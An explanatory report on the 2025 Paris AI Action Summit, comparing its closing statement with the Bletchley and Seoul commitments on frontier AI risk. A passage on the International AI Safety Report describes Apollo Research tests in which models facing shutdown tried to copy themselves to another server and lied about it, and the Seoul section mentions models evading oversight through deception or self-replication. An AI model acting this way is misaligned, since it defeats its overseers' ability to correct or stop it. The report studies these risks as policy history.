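# The 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and the sidelining of AI safety

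## What the Bletchley and Seoul summits agreed on AI risk

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, after Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *France's AI Action Summit*. Critics hold that the French hosts sidelined the dangers of the most capable AI systems, which the series existed to address. Defenders reply that the earlier meetings had been too narrow.

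The dispute depends on what governments and companies had promised before Paris. Most of those promises are in five documents, one from Bletchley and four from Seoul.

### Basic terms

The summits used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, so a model at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category once newer models overtake it. The EU's AI Act instead initially used a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of training, which only a handful of models had passed at the time, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

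Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from frontier models, which can come through misuse or loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Biased hiring software also causes harm, but it does not require a frontier model, and much of the argument about the summits is over how much attention governments owe to such everyday harms.

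An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom created the first one around the time of the Bletchley summit by converting an existing taskforce, and gave it £100 million, far more than its American or European equivalents received. The United States founded its own around the same time. Several institutes have since changed their names, including the American one, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

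### The Bletchley Declaration

In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month all three met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that the United Kingdom could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. Shortly before it opened, he complained that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and said "We should not rely on them marking their own homework." But he also said Britain would not rush to regulate.

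Hawks in Sunak's own party opposed inviting China, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Nobody was sure Beijing would accept the invitation, but a Chinese delegation came and endorsed the text. Ritchie and colleagues count this as the first time all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) on 1 November 2023. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, the larger European states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The African countries were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

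The Bletchley Declaration covers frontier risk in one paragraph. It attributes the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also raises a concern that still applies, which is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their capabilities are hard to predict. The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that frontier systems could amplify disinformation. In a phrase people still quote, the declaration warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It doesn't oblige any government to act, but the United States and China both endorsed it, and no text that governments agreed at Seoul has the endorsement of both.

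The declaration's plan for dealing with frontier risk has two parts:

- Governments would identify the risks that worry them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, updating it as capabilities grow.
- Each government would build its own risk-based policies. These could include more transparency from developers, tools for safety testing, and expertise inside the state.

The countries agreed to share evidence and let each government set its own rules. The text notes that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", which allowed governments with little else in common to sign. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, led the scientific review that brought the evidence together. Its first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit.

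The Bletchley Declaration's wording on companies is soft. The governments said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. CSIS, in a May 2024 briefing, read this as a call on developers to submit models for safety testing, which is firmer than the text. A smaller group made a firmer promise the next day, 2 November, when leaders of ten countries and the EU met companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, and China is not among them. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the governments undertook to develop state-led evaluation, "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their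 next models.

The declaration's signatories also promised to keep meeting. They looked forward to a gathering in 2024 and referred to "future international AI Safety Summits", but neither the Seoul summit nor the Paris summit used that name.

### The four Seoul documents

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The organisers billed it as a "mini summit", and attendance fell, but it produced more documents than Bletchley had. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces the three texts that governments agreed. Sixteen companies agreed to a fourth.

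In the Seoul declaration, leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and asked that international talks on AI cover all three. They called for national rules that work together across borders, supported the creation of more safety institutes, and noted the companies' promises. They named no particular frontier danger, but concern about risk had not faded by Seoul, as the more detailed ministers' text shows.

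The same leaders attached a statement of intent on safety science, setting out a "shared ambition" to link their institutes in an international network. It said the institutes "may" share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build evaluations together. That wording deliberately left each activity optional, but there were at least real institutes to connect. CSIS's May 2024 briefing, *The AI Seoul Summit*, reports that Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced institutes of their own, and that the European Commission's AI Office would fill that role for the EU. CSIS considered this growth one of the summit's two substantive results because governments would soon have far more capacity to examine models themselves.

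The network's membership changed as it formed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, listed the eleven signatories of the annex, including Germany and Italy. By early 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, listed the members as the EU's AI Office and nine countries, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy absent.

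In a statement on the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative described severe AI risks more specifically than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model could pose such a risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors, such as a terrorist group, to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also included models with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting themselves without human permission. Laboratories can test for these behaviours, which Bletchley had covered only with the abstract phrase "issues of control".

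They also planned to define thresholds, meaning stated levels of model capability at which the risk would be severe without countermeasures. The ministers said this judgement might take into account the model's capabilities and propensities, the strength of its safeguards against attack, the larger system around it, and how people could foreseeably misuse it. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe.

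The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the news under a headline about "red lines". The ministers' own statement was more tentative. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit in Paris.

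The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the most specific promises of the four. Sixteen companies signed them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. Such a framework sets out how a company will identify severe risks in its models and when it will not develop or release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such documents, and the commitments drew on them.

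The full text, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close its models come.
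3. It says in advance how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding the files that contain the model against theft.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the line. Where no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last promise is strong, but how it applies depends on the company's own judgement. The company sets the thresholds (with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate), decides whether a model has crossed them, and may later revise its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold details when publishing them would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The commitments provide for no inspector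 and no penalty. They did call for a public document by a set deadline, so by February 2025 anyone could see which companies had published one. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that further organisations joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

### Which texts China signed

China's signature at Bletchley was the diplomatic prize of 2023, and it did not recur at Seoul.

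| Document | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with AI companies | Not a party |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not a party |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not a party |
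| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign |

China's absence from the leaders' declaration and its annex is weak evidence of Chinese views. CSIS explains that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' day, and the two texts came from the same governments that had met without China on the second day at Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues write that China "refrained from signing" the declaration, but Beijing did not really have that choice.

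Chinese officials attended the ministerial session in Seoul, but China did not sign the ministerial statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments that attended but not among those that adopted the text. The British list of signatories and MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, match this account. *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, says Chinese representatives did sign a ministerial statement, but the official lists are stronger evidence. The foundation may have been thinking of the company commitments, which do include Zhipu.ai. The British government said only that China had taken part in the discussions and that Britain looked forward to further ones, without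 explaining why China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministerial list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

### Opportunity language before Paris

The Bletchley summit covered AI's benefits as well as its dangers. The declaration's first sentence is about AI's "enormous global opportunities", and its second paragraph lists health, education, food security, clean energy and the United Nations' development goals. The signatories also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. One of the summit's five official objectives was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. The British hosts announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, working with innovators in Africa and with partners including Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation. Sunak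 (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, spoke of seizing the opportunities of "the greatest breakthrough of our own time" before he discussed keeping people safe.

Bletchley had no separate work programme for AI's opportunities. At Seoul, they made up two of the three headings, with innovation and inclusivity joining safety. The Korea Economic Institute recounts that President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Sunak wrote a joint article on "innovation, safety, and inclusivity" before the summit. The leaders then met under the title "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the UK Government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers went on to write whole sections on access to AI resources for small firms and universities, AI in public services, retraining workers, and low-power chips and greener data centres. Several of these themes returned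 in Paris.

The summit's title had also changed and no longer included the word "safety". The leaders who signed in Seoul, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, accepted the new title, writing that they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France.

Some observers complained at the time that the added topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual in a crowded calendar of AI diplomacy. CSIS reports this complaint and grants that it "has some merit". The Seoul texts only partly support it. Safety had to share the agenda, but the ministers described severe risks more precisely than any Bletchley text had. A broader summit could evidently still produce more precise language on risk if participants pushed for it.

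### Early objections

Other critics thought the first two summits too narrow. Most of the world's governments took no part in either, and no African, Latin American or Middle Eastern leader signed the Seoul Declaration. CSIS later contrasted the Paris statement with Seoul's "only 11" signatories, mostly from the West. That figure covers only the leaders' text; the ministerial statement has 28 signatories, including Rwanda and Indonesia. The complaint applies better to the fixed group of rich countries that dealt with the companies and set up the institute network. Velasco and colleagues, thirty authors from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, described a trade-off in which a small group reaches concrete results more easily but outsiders may not accept its authority. They warned that relying heavily on the network could leave China and others feeling excluded. According to Belfield,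 China had by then promised its own safety institute.

A second complaint, made partly by summit participants, concerned harms that people already suffer. At Bletchley some participants argued that AI's effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and many wanted governments to tackle bias, crime and false narratives as energetically as frontier risk. In the wider debate about regulating frontier models, opponents argued that such rules would centralise power and target speculative threats. At Seoul the French speaker, Verdier, accepted the need to prepare for existential risk but also stressed everyday concerns such as bias, the future of work and human rights. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, welcomed this in its *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, which described him as "resolute" about those concerns.

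The Bletchley signatories wrote that fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight were "critically important" and that tackling them was urgent. But the declaration's closing agenda covers only frontier risk, and for the other issues the signatories pointed to work in other forums. Someone who cared mainly about discrimination could fairly say that the summit acknowledged the problem but did not assign any work on it.

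Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some also suggested a stricter principle, that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it and that governments should presume it dangerous until then. The chair's summary listed both ideas for later summits. The Seoul summit made nothing compulsory, but it adopted a weaker version of the second idea, in which a company would satisfy itself that the risk was below a threshold it had set.

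Peter Kyle, then the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, had objected to this from the start. After the Bletchley Declaration, he called for binding requirements on the companies that build powerful AI, and said it was "not good enough" for Sunak to warn of grave national security risks and then refuse to rush into regulation. Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won and Kyle became technology secretary, but his government had still not passed such a law when the Paris summit opened.

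## How France changed the agenda for Paris

France's offer to host grew out of its industrial policy as well as the Bletchley summit. In March 2024 a government commission delivered a national AI strategy to President Emmanuel Macron. Its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who has a doctorate in AI and used to run the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. The commission made 25 recommendations, including a large computing hub for France and Europe, and urged the country to invest before it fell further behind the United States. Bouverot later told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that France volunteered to host "as a result of that", and because the British had held the first summit. Macron chose her to organise the Paris summit.

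### Why "Safety" left the title

The leaders at Seoul were already using the new name on 21 May 2024. A photograph in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) shows Bouverot that day at the Élysée, where Macron had gathered people from the AI sector.

Bouverot explained the summit's name in a podcast interview on 19 July. The host, Tammy Haddad, asked whether France had dropped "safety" so that AI would be for everyone. Bouverot replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She said the name included "action" because, after two summits, people needed to see that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

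She also thought the earlier agenda meant little to most people, and asked what a summit on frontier models or red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean for citizens around the world. She wanted to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and coping with climate change. She also wanted more than a conversation for "the happy few". Countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia had told her loudly that they needed computing power, data and practical training.

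In the same interview, Bouverot differed more deeply from Bletchley over where the danger in AI lies. A faulty software update had disrupted computers around the world that day, and Haddad asked what it meant for AI. Bouverot answered that chatbots were not "critical systems", since losing access to one is annoying but does not delay your flight. She would scrutinize AI where industries such as aviation use it, and manage it with the kind of procedures those industries already have. The Seoul ministers had located severe risk in the model itself, which can have dangerous abilities before any industry adopts it. If one accepts Bouverot's premise, there is little reason to build a summit around frontier models.

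She called safety testing "a track where we want to continue" and said she was following the network of safety institutes. But she wanted to "take stock" of companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones. Her preferred next step was technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them. She accepted that governments would keep national security tests secret, but thought results on matters such as privacy should be public.

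### Five tracks

From the summer of 2024, more than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and NGOs met in five working groups. A steering committee of about 40 countries and international institutions set their general direction. India joined as co-chair of the summit. The Artificial Intelligence Action Summit press kit lists the five tracks and the envoy in charge of each.

| Track | Envoy | What the organisers wanted from it |
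|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A shared source of data, open models and tools that any country could use |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Training, talks with unions, and observatories to track AI's effect on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption, more infrastructure, respect for copyright |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Work on cybersecurity, malicious use, disinformation and discrimination |
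| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A common framework that includes countries outside the existing AI bodies |

Frontier risk fell under the trust track, which covered only misuse. Poupard, a former head of the French cybersecurity agency, had a brief that included "identifying and controlling the serious risks that could result from malicious use". The track's description does not mention loss of control, the other half of frontier risk, although the Seoul ministers had written about it at some length nine months earlier.

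The organisers' case for moving on from Bletchley was, on paper, a plan to continue the safety work by different means. They divided the work into science, solutions and standards, and credited Bletchley with starting the science by setting out to build a solid consensus. They wrote that the time had come for open technical tools and common standards that would bring countries together around "high levels of safety and security".

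Safety was one aim among several. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives for the event: access to "independent, safe and reliable AI" for a wide range of users, AI that does less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive global governance. The public consultation before the summit had a similar emphasis. Its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), describes the consultation as a search for ways to make AI an opportunity for all while preventing abusive uses.

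The case for inclusion was that, according to the press kit, seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. France was one of the seven. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry who stressed that he spoke only for himself, told a parliamentary committee that diplomats had hardly discussed the gap between North and South. He pointed to the poorly paid workers in the South whose labour goes into the data sets that dominant AI companies exploit. Bouverot made a similar point about testing, remarking that governments without a testing institute were left wondering what was going on.

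None of this required the organisers to leave out loss of control. Bengio, who wanted loss of control treated seriously, said he "completely" embraced the mission of helping poorer countries. But a two-day summit has limited room, and Bouverot openly acknowledged that the organisers had been selective. "We don't want to solve everything," she said. "We can't, nobody can."

### What Bouverot said about science fiction

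On 10 February, at the opening ceremony in the Grand Palais, Bouverot said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who was in Paris, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the opening address told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The sentence Xinhua quoted does not mention risk or any group of people.

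Bouverot had been using the phrase for some time. In the press kit, she wrote that she wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". Five days before the opening, she told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than science fiction (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Both times she was talking about how the public sees AI.

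She came closer to what Ó hÉigeartaigh heard in a press interview published just before the summit. She said that Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, and that "there was a bit of a science fiction moment". She also said of AI systems escaping human control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." The paraphrase combines these two remarks. It is a reasonable reading of her views, but she did not say it in those words, and she did not accuse any particular scientist or organisation of spreading fiction.

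The venue encouraged the harsher reading. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall with the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Bouverot's statements were mixed. "We need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks," she told the French Tech Journal in *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, and she said the same about helping AI towards good outcomes.

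### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. Bengio and roughly 100 experts wrote it, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD backed it.

On misuse, the experts reported that general-purpose models could already handle cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity and were improving fast. They could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Recent models had also shown some ability to give instructions and troubleshooting advice for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. In one set of experiments, a model sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access. Even with a good plan, making a working weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical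 skill.

The experts were more divided over loss of control. They broadly agreed that current models lacked the capabilities to cause it, but disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention anyway. They also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may impose measures that prove useless if they act early, but may have no time left to act if they wait for conclusive evidence.

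Bouverot said France wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". The consensus on loss of control covered only the models of early 2025, and there was disagreement about what would come after them. Her remark leaves out that disagreement, which doesn't show that the subject can be left off the agenda.

Bengio argued that the same uncertainty called for precaution instead. He cited recent research that he said was increasing concern among scientists. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had put leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, into a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. The attempts failed and the scenario was artificial, so the tests showed a tendency to be studied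 rather than a present danger.

The report would have suited a broad summit, because it also covered jobs, market concentration, privacy, copyright, AI's environmental impact and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. Most of these topics were on the French list too.

### The safety work on the official programme

The organisers planned a week of events, beginning on 6 and 7 February with an academic conference on AI, science and society at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, followed by a weekend on culture. The forum at the Grand Palais on 10 February had talks and round tables "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence", and ended with a dinner at the Élysée for leaders and prominent figures in AI. Heads of state and government met in plenary on 11 February, while companies and investors held a business day at Station F, a start-up campus.

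In the press kit, the organisers promised that the week would open with the latest established science, but they did not name the International AI Safety Report. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the report was discussed in "a back room", and Campos and Touzet say that the summit sidelined the scientists behind it. According to CSIS, Bengio was everywhere at the side events.

The companies' frameworks were due by this summit, and the organisers had said they would use it to take stock of such promises. Three accounts agree that this did not happen on the main stage. Campos and Touzet write that the programme included no follow-up with the companies. CSIS, a less partisan observer, reports that many companies had met the commitment, but that none presented its framework at the summit and they used the stage for new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that participants hastily arranged the presentations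 themselves, in hotels around Paris.

This is the clearest gap between what the French said they would do and what they did. Bouverot had argued against new promises because governments should first examine the old ones. Without that examination, the argument is much weaker, because the companies were neither asked for new promises nor publicly questioned about the old ones.

CSIS counted about 100 side events over some ten days around the summit. The French government organised some of them, and some dealt with frontier risk, particularly loss of human control. At one official event on security, on 11 February, between 250 and 300 AI developers and cybersecurity specialists were due to spend half a day rehearsing crises involving AI systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers excised risk rather than just deprioritising it. That is close to other accounts of the main hall, but too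 strong for the week as a whole. People who wanted to discuss frontier risk could find others to discuss it with, though they could not easily do so with a head of government in the room.

### What was announced

The largest results of the Paris summit were investments. On 9 February Macron said on television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years. Piquard reported in Le Monde, in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, that Macron called this the French equivalent of Stargate, the plan President Donald Trump had announced in January for $500 billion of private investment in American AI infrastructure over four years. The two sums are roughly comparable per person, because the United States has about five times as many people as France.

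At that point, the French total consisted of pledges of private money, much of it foreign. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30 billion to €50 billion for one very large data centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged another €20 billion. Together they accounted for about half of the total or more.

Macron closed the first day with a speech promoting France as a place to build data centres (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He said France had 35 sites ready and more low-carbon nuclear electricity than it used, so it had no need to "drill, baby, drill" as in America, because "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". He also promised to simplify rules and to approve data centres as fast as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He supported copyright and the protection of children. He left "smart regulation"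 for the leaders' meeting the next day, and did not mention misuse or loss of control.

On 11 February Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion European plan. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission added €50 billion. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) says the companies and investors would spend their share over five years. About €20 billion of the total would go to four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models.

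The smaller initiatives match Bouverot's aims more closely. Current AI, a new foundation for public interest AI, would pay for open data sets and tools, for instance in languages that AI companies neglect. SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* lists the Élysée's announcement of 11 February, which described a partnership of philanthropies, technology companies and governments, including India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Chile. Current AI started with $400 million. A week before the announcement, the chairman of the Assembly's foreign affairs committee had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years, so most of the money had yet to come.

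France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI, with 11 countries and 37 technology companies. Its members want common ways of measuring AI's environmental impact and more efficient hardware and models. This subject had not been a main theme at earlier summits in the series. In their press kit, the French cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. The closing statement, in the French text published by the Gendarmerie nationale, adds an observatory on AI and energy at the International Energy Agency and a further effort to study AI's effects on work.

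Some of the announcements concerned safety in the everyday sense. A group called ROOST, with support from OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, presented a project to build free tools for detecting child sexual abuse material. France also set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government's brochure *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presents as a way to build public trust. The announcements did not include the kind of safety standard that Bouverot had proposed in July as the successor to voluntary promises. The actions that governments agreed in Paris, as listed by CSIS, concern access, the environment and jobs.

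### Why the agenda changed

The organisers were open about wanting investment. Bouverot told the Assembly that the summit had a "clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and she repeated it when a member asked what concrete outcome she hoped for. Macron told his audience to choose Europe and France for AI, and said that "this is exactly what this summit is about". Landi (2025) reported the same pitch in *‘Long live AI’* in the Independent, with Britain named among the rivals. Wider access and more concrete uses are equally well documented as motives, from July 2024 onwards. Together, these documented motives are enough to explain most of the change.

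The events of January 2025 came too late to explain the change in agenda. Trump took office on 20 January and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had tried to strengthen safety checks. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. By then the summit's title was at least eight months old, and the working groups had been meeting since the summer. Bouverot had given her July interview before the American election.

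Michel Guiniot, a member of the Assembly from the far-right National Rally, still suspected American influence. He noted that the title of a round table on AI governance included the word "efficient", shortly after Trump had created a department of government efficiency. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well before the previous fortnight and not for political reasons. The chronology supports her on the broad themes, though not necessarily on the word "efficient".

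Bouverot told the Assembly that DeepSeek proved that open source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered newcomers a cheaper and more agile route, an argument the French had made before. The French developers Mistral and Kyutai had already taken that route. She also complained that DeepSeek's model could give slanted answers on political questions. Nocetti cautioned that the model was not fully open, since the company had not released all its data. Neither cited DeepSeek as a reason to spend less time on frontier risk, and any claim that it had that effect is guesswork.

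The new American administration may well have changed the summit's tone rather than the plan. In his DFRLab analysis, Mark Scott connects the turn from safety to competition with new leadership in Washington and Brussels. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Paris was about "adapting to post-election political realities". Macron's speech gives them some support, since he compared his €109 billion with American announcements and said that Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". But he attributed the urgency to investors, who had told him that France was too slow. He also favored lighter rules before Trump's return, when the French government and Mistral both lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act.

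Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of the harms people already suffer from AI was also "notably muted". This fits the economic explanation better than the official one, because those harms should have received more attention if the French had simply wanted to replace speculative dangers with real ones. He is only one witness, however, and a critic. These harms did come up on the first day, when Christy Hoffman, head of the international trade union federation UNI, warned that AI could become "yet another engine of inequality".

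## What the Paris statement says about risk, compared with the earlier texts

On 11 February 2025, governments at the Paris summit issued the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which has six numbered paragraphs and just under 800 words. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits in one paragraph, but never mentioned the dangers that had prompted the series, such as biological weapons made with a model's help or systems that escape human control.

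### Access, energy and jobs

The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with development policy. The signatories tied their work to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and based it on three principles: science, solutions and standards. The organisers' press kit had used the same three words to explain how the safety work would continue, but the statement sets out the principles without mentioning safety. The solutions are "open AI models", and the standards are to be "in line with international frameworks".

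The second paragraph is mostly about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. In the third, after a long list of existing work by the UN, the OECD, the African Union, the G7 and others, the signatories set six priorities:

1. Make AI accessible, to reduce digital divides.
2. Ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.
3. Help innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration.
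4. Encourage uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets.
5. Make AI sustainable for people and the planet.
6. Reinforce international cooperation on governance.

"Safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives in the second priority, and the word appears in no other priority. The priorities follow the summit's five working tracks fairly closely, with the environment added.

The statement then lists three actions, with verbs that get weaker from first to last. In the first, founding members "have launched" a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, model development, audits, computing power and training. A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the first official release, names nine founders: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Most signatories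 therefore endorsed a platform they had not joined.

The signatories write that they "have discussed" energy, and they welcome an observatory at the International Energy Agency. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April and collect data on AI's electricity needs, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. The signatories call their discussion of energy the first of its kind at a summit, but at most the format was new, in that it included companies and civil society. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers had already asked developers to consider their energy consumption and had thanked the hosts for their work on "sustainability and resilience".

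On jobs, the signatories only "recognize the need" to know more, and propose a network of observatories to anticipate how AI will affect workplaces, training and education.

These measures are modest, though people outside government wanted some of them. Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the platform "promising". He was commenting on a leaked draft the week before the summit, in *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. He also wanted stronger international work against systemic risks and harms to particular groups, but the final text has nothing on either.

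### Governance through the United Nations

In the fourth paragraph, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, two new bodies outlined in the Global Digital Compact that the UN General Assembly had adopted. They asked that governance efforts complement rather than duplicate one another. They also called for a "global reflection" on a list of questions that begins with safety, continues with innovation, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity, and ends with consumer protection.

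The Paris signatories promised to set up a scientific panel at the UN, where every country has a seat. This answers the complaint that the first two summits had left out most of the world. But the signatories did not mention the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that the summits already had, although the Seoul ministers had said they looked forward to its publication before Paris.

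The statement's last paragraph lists coming events, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but not the Indian summit that became the next in the series.

### The paragraph on "Trust and Safety"

The fifth paragraph, which is 69 words long, is the only one about safety. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to "continue the work on AI transparency".

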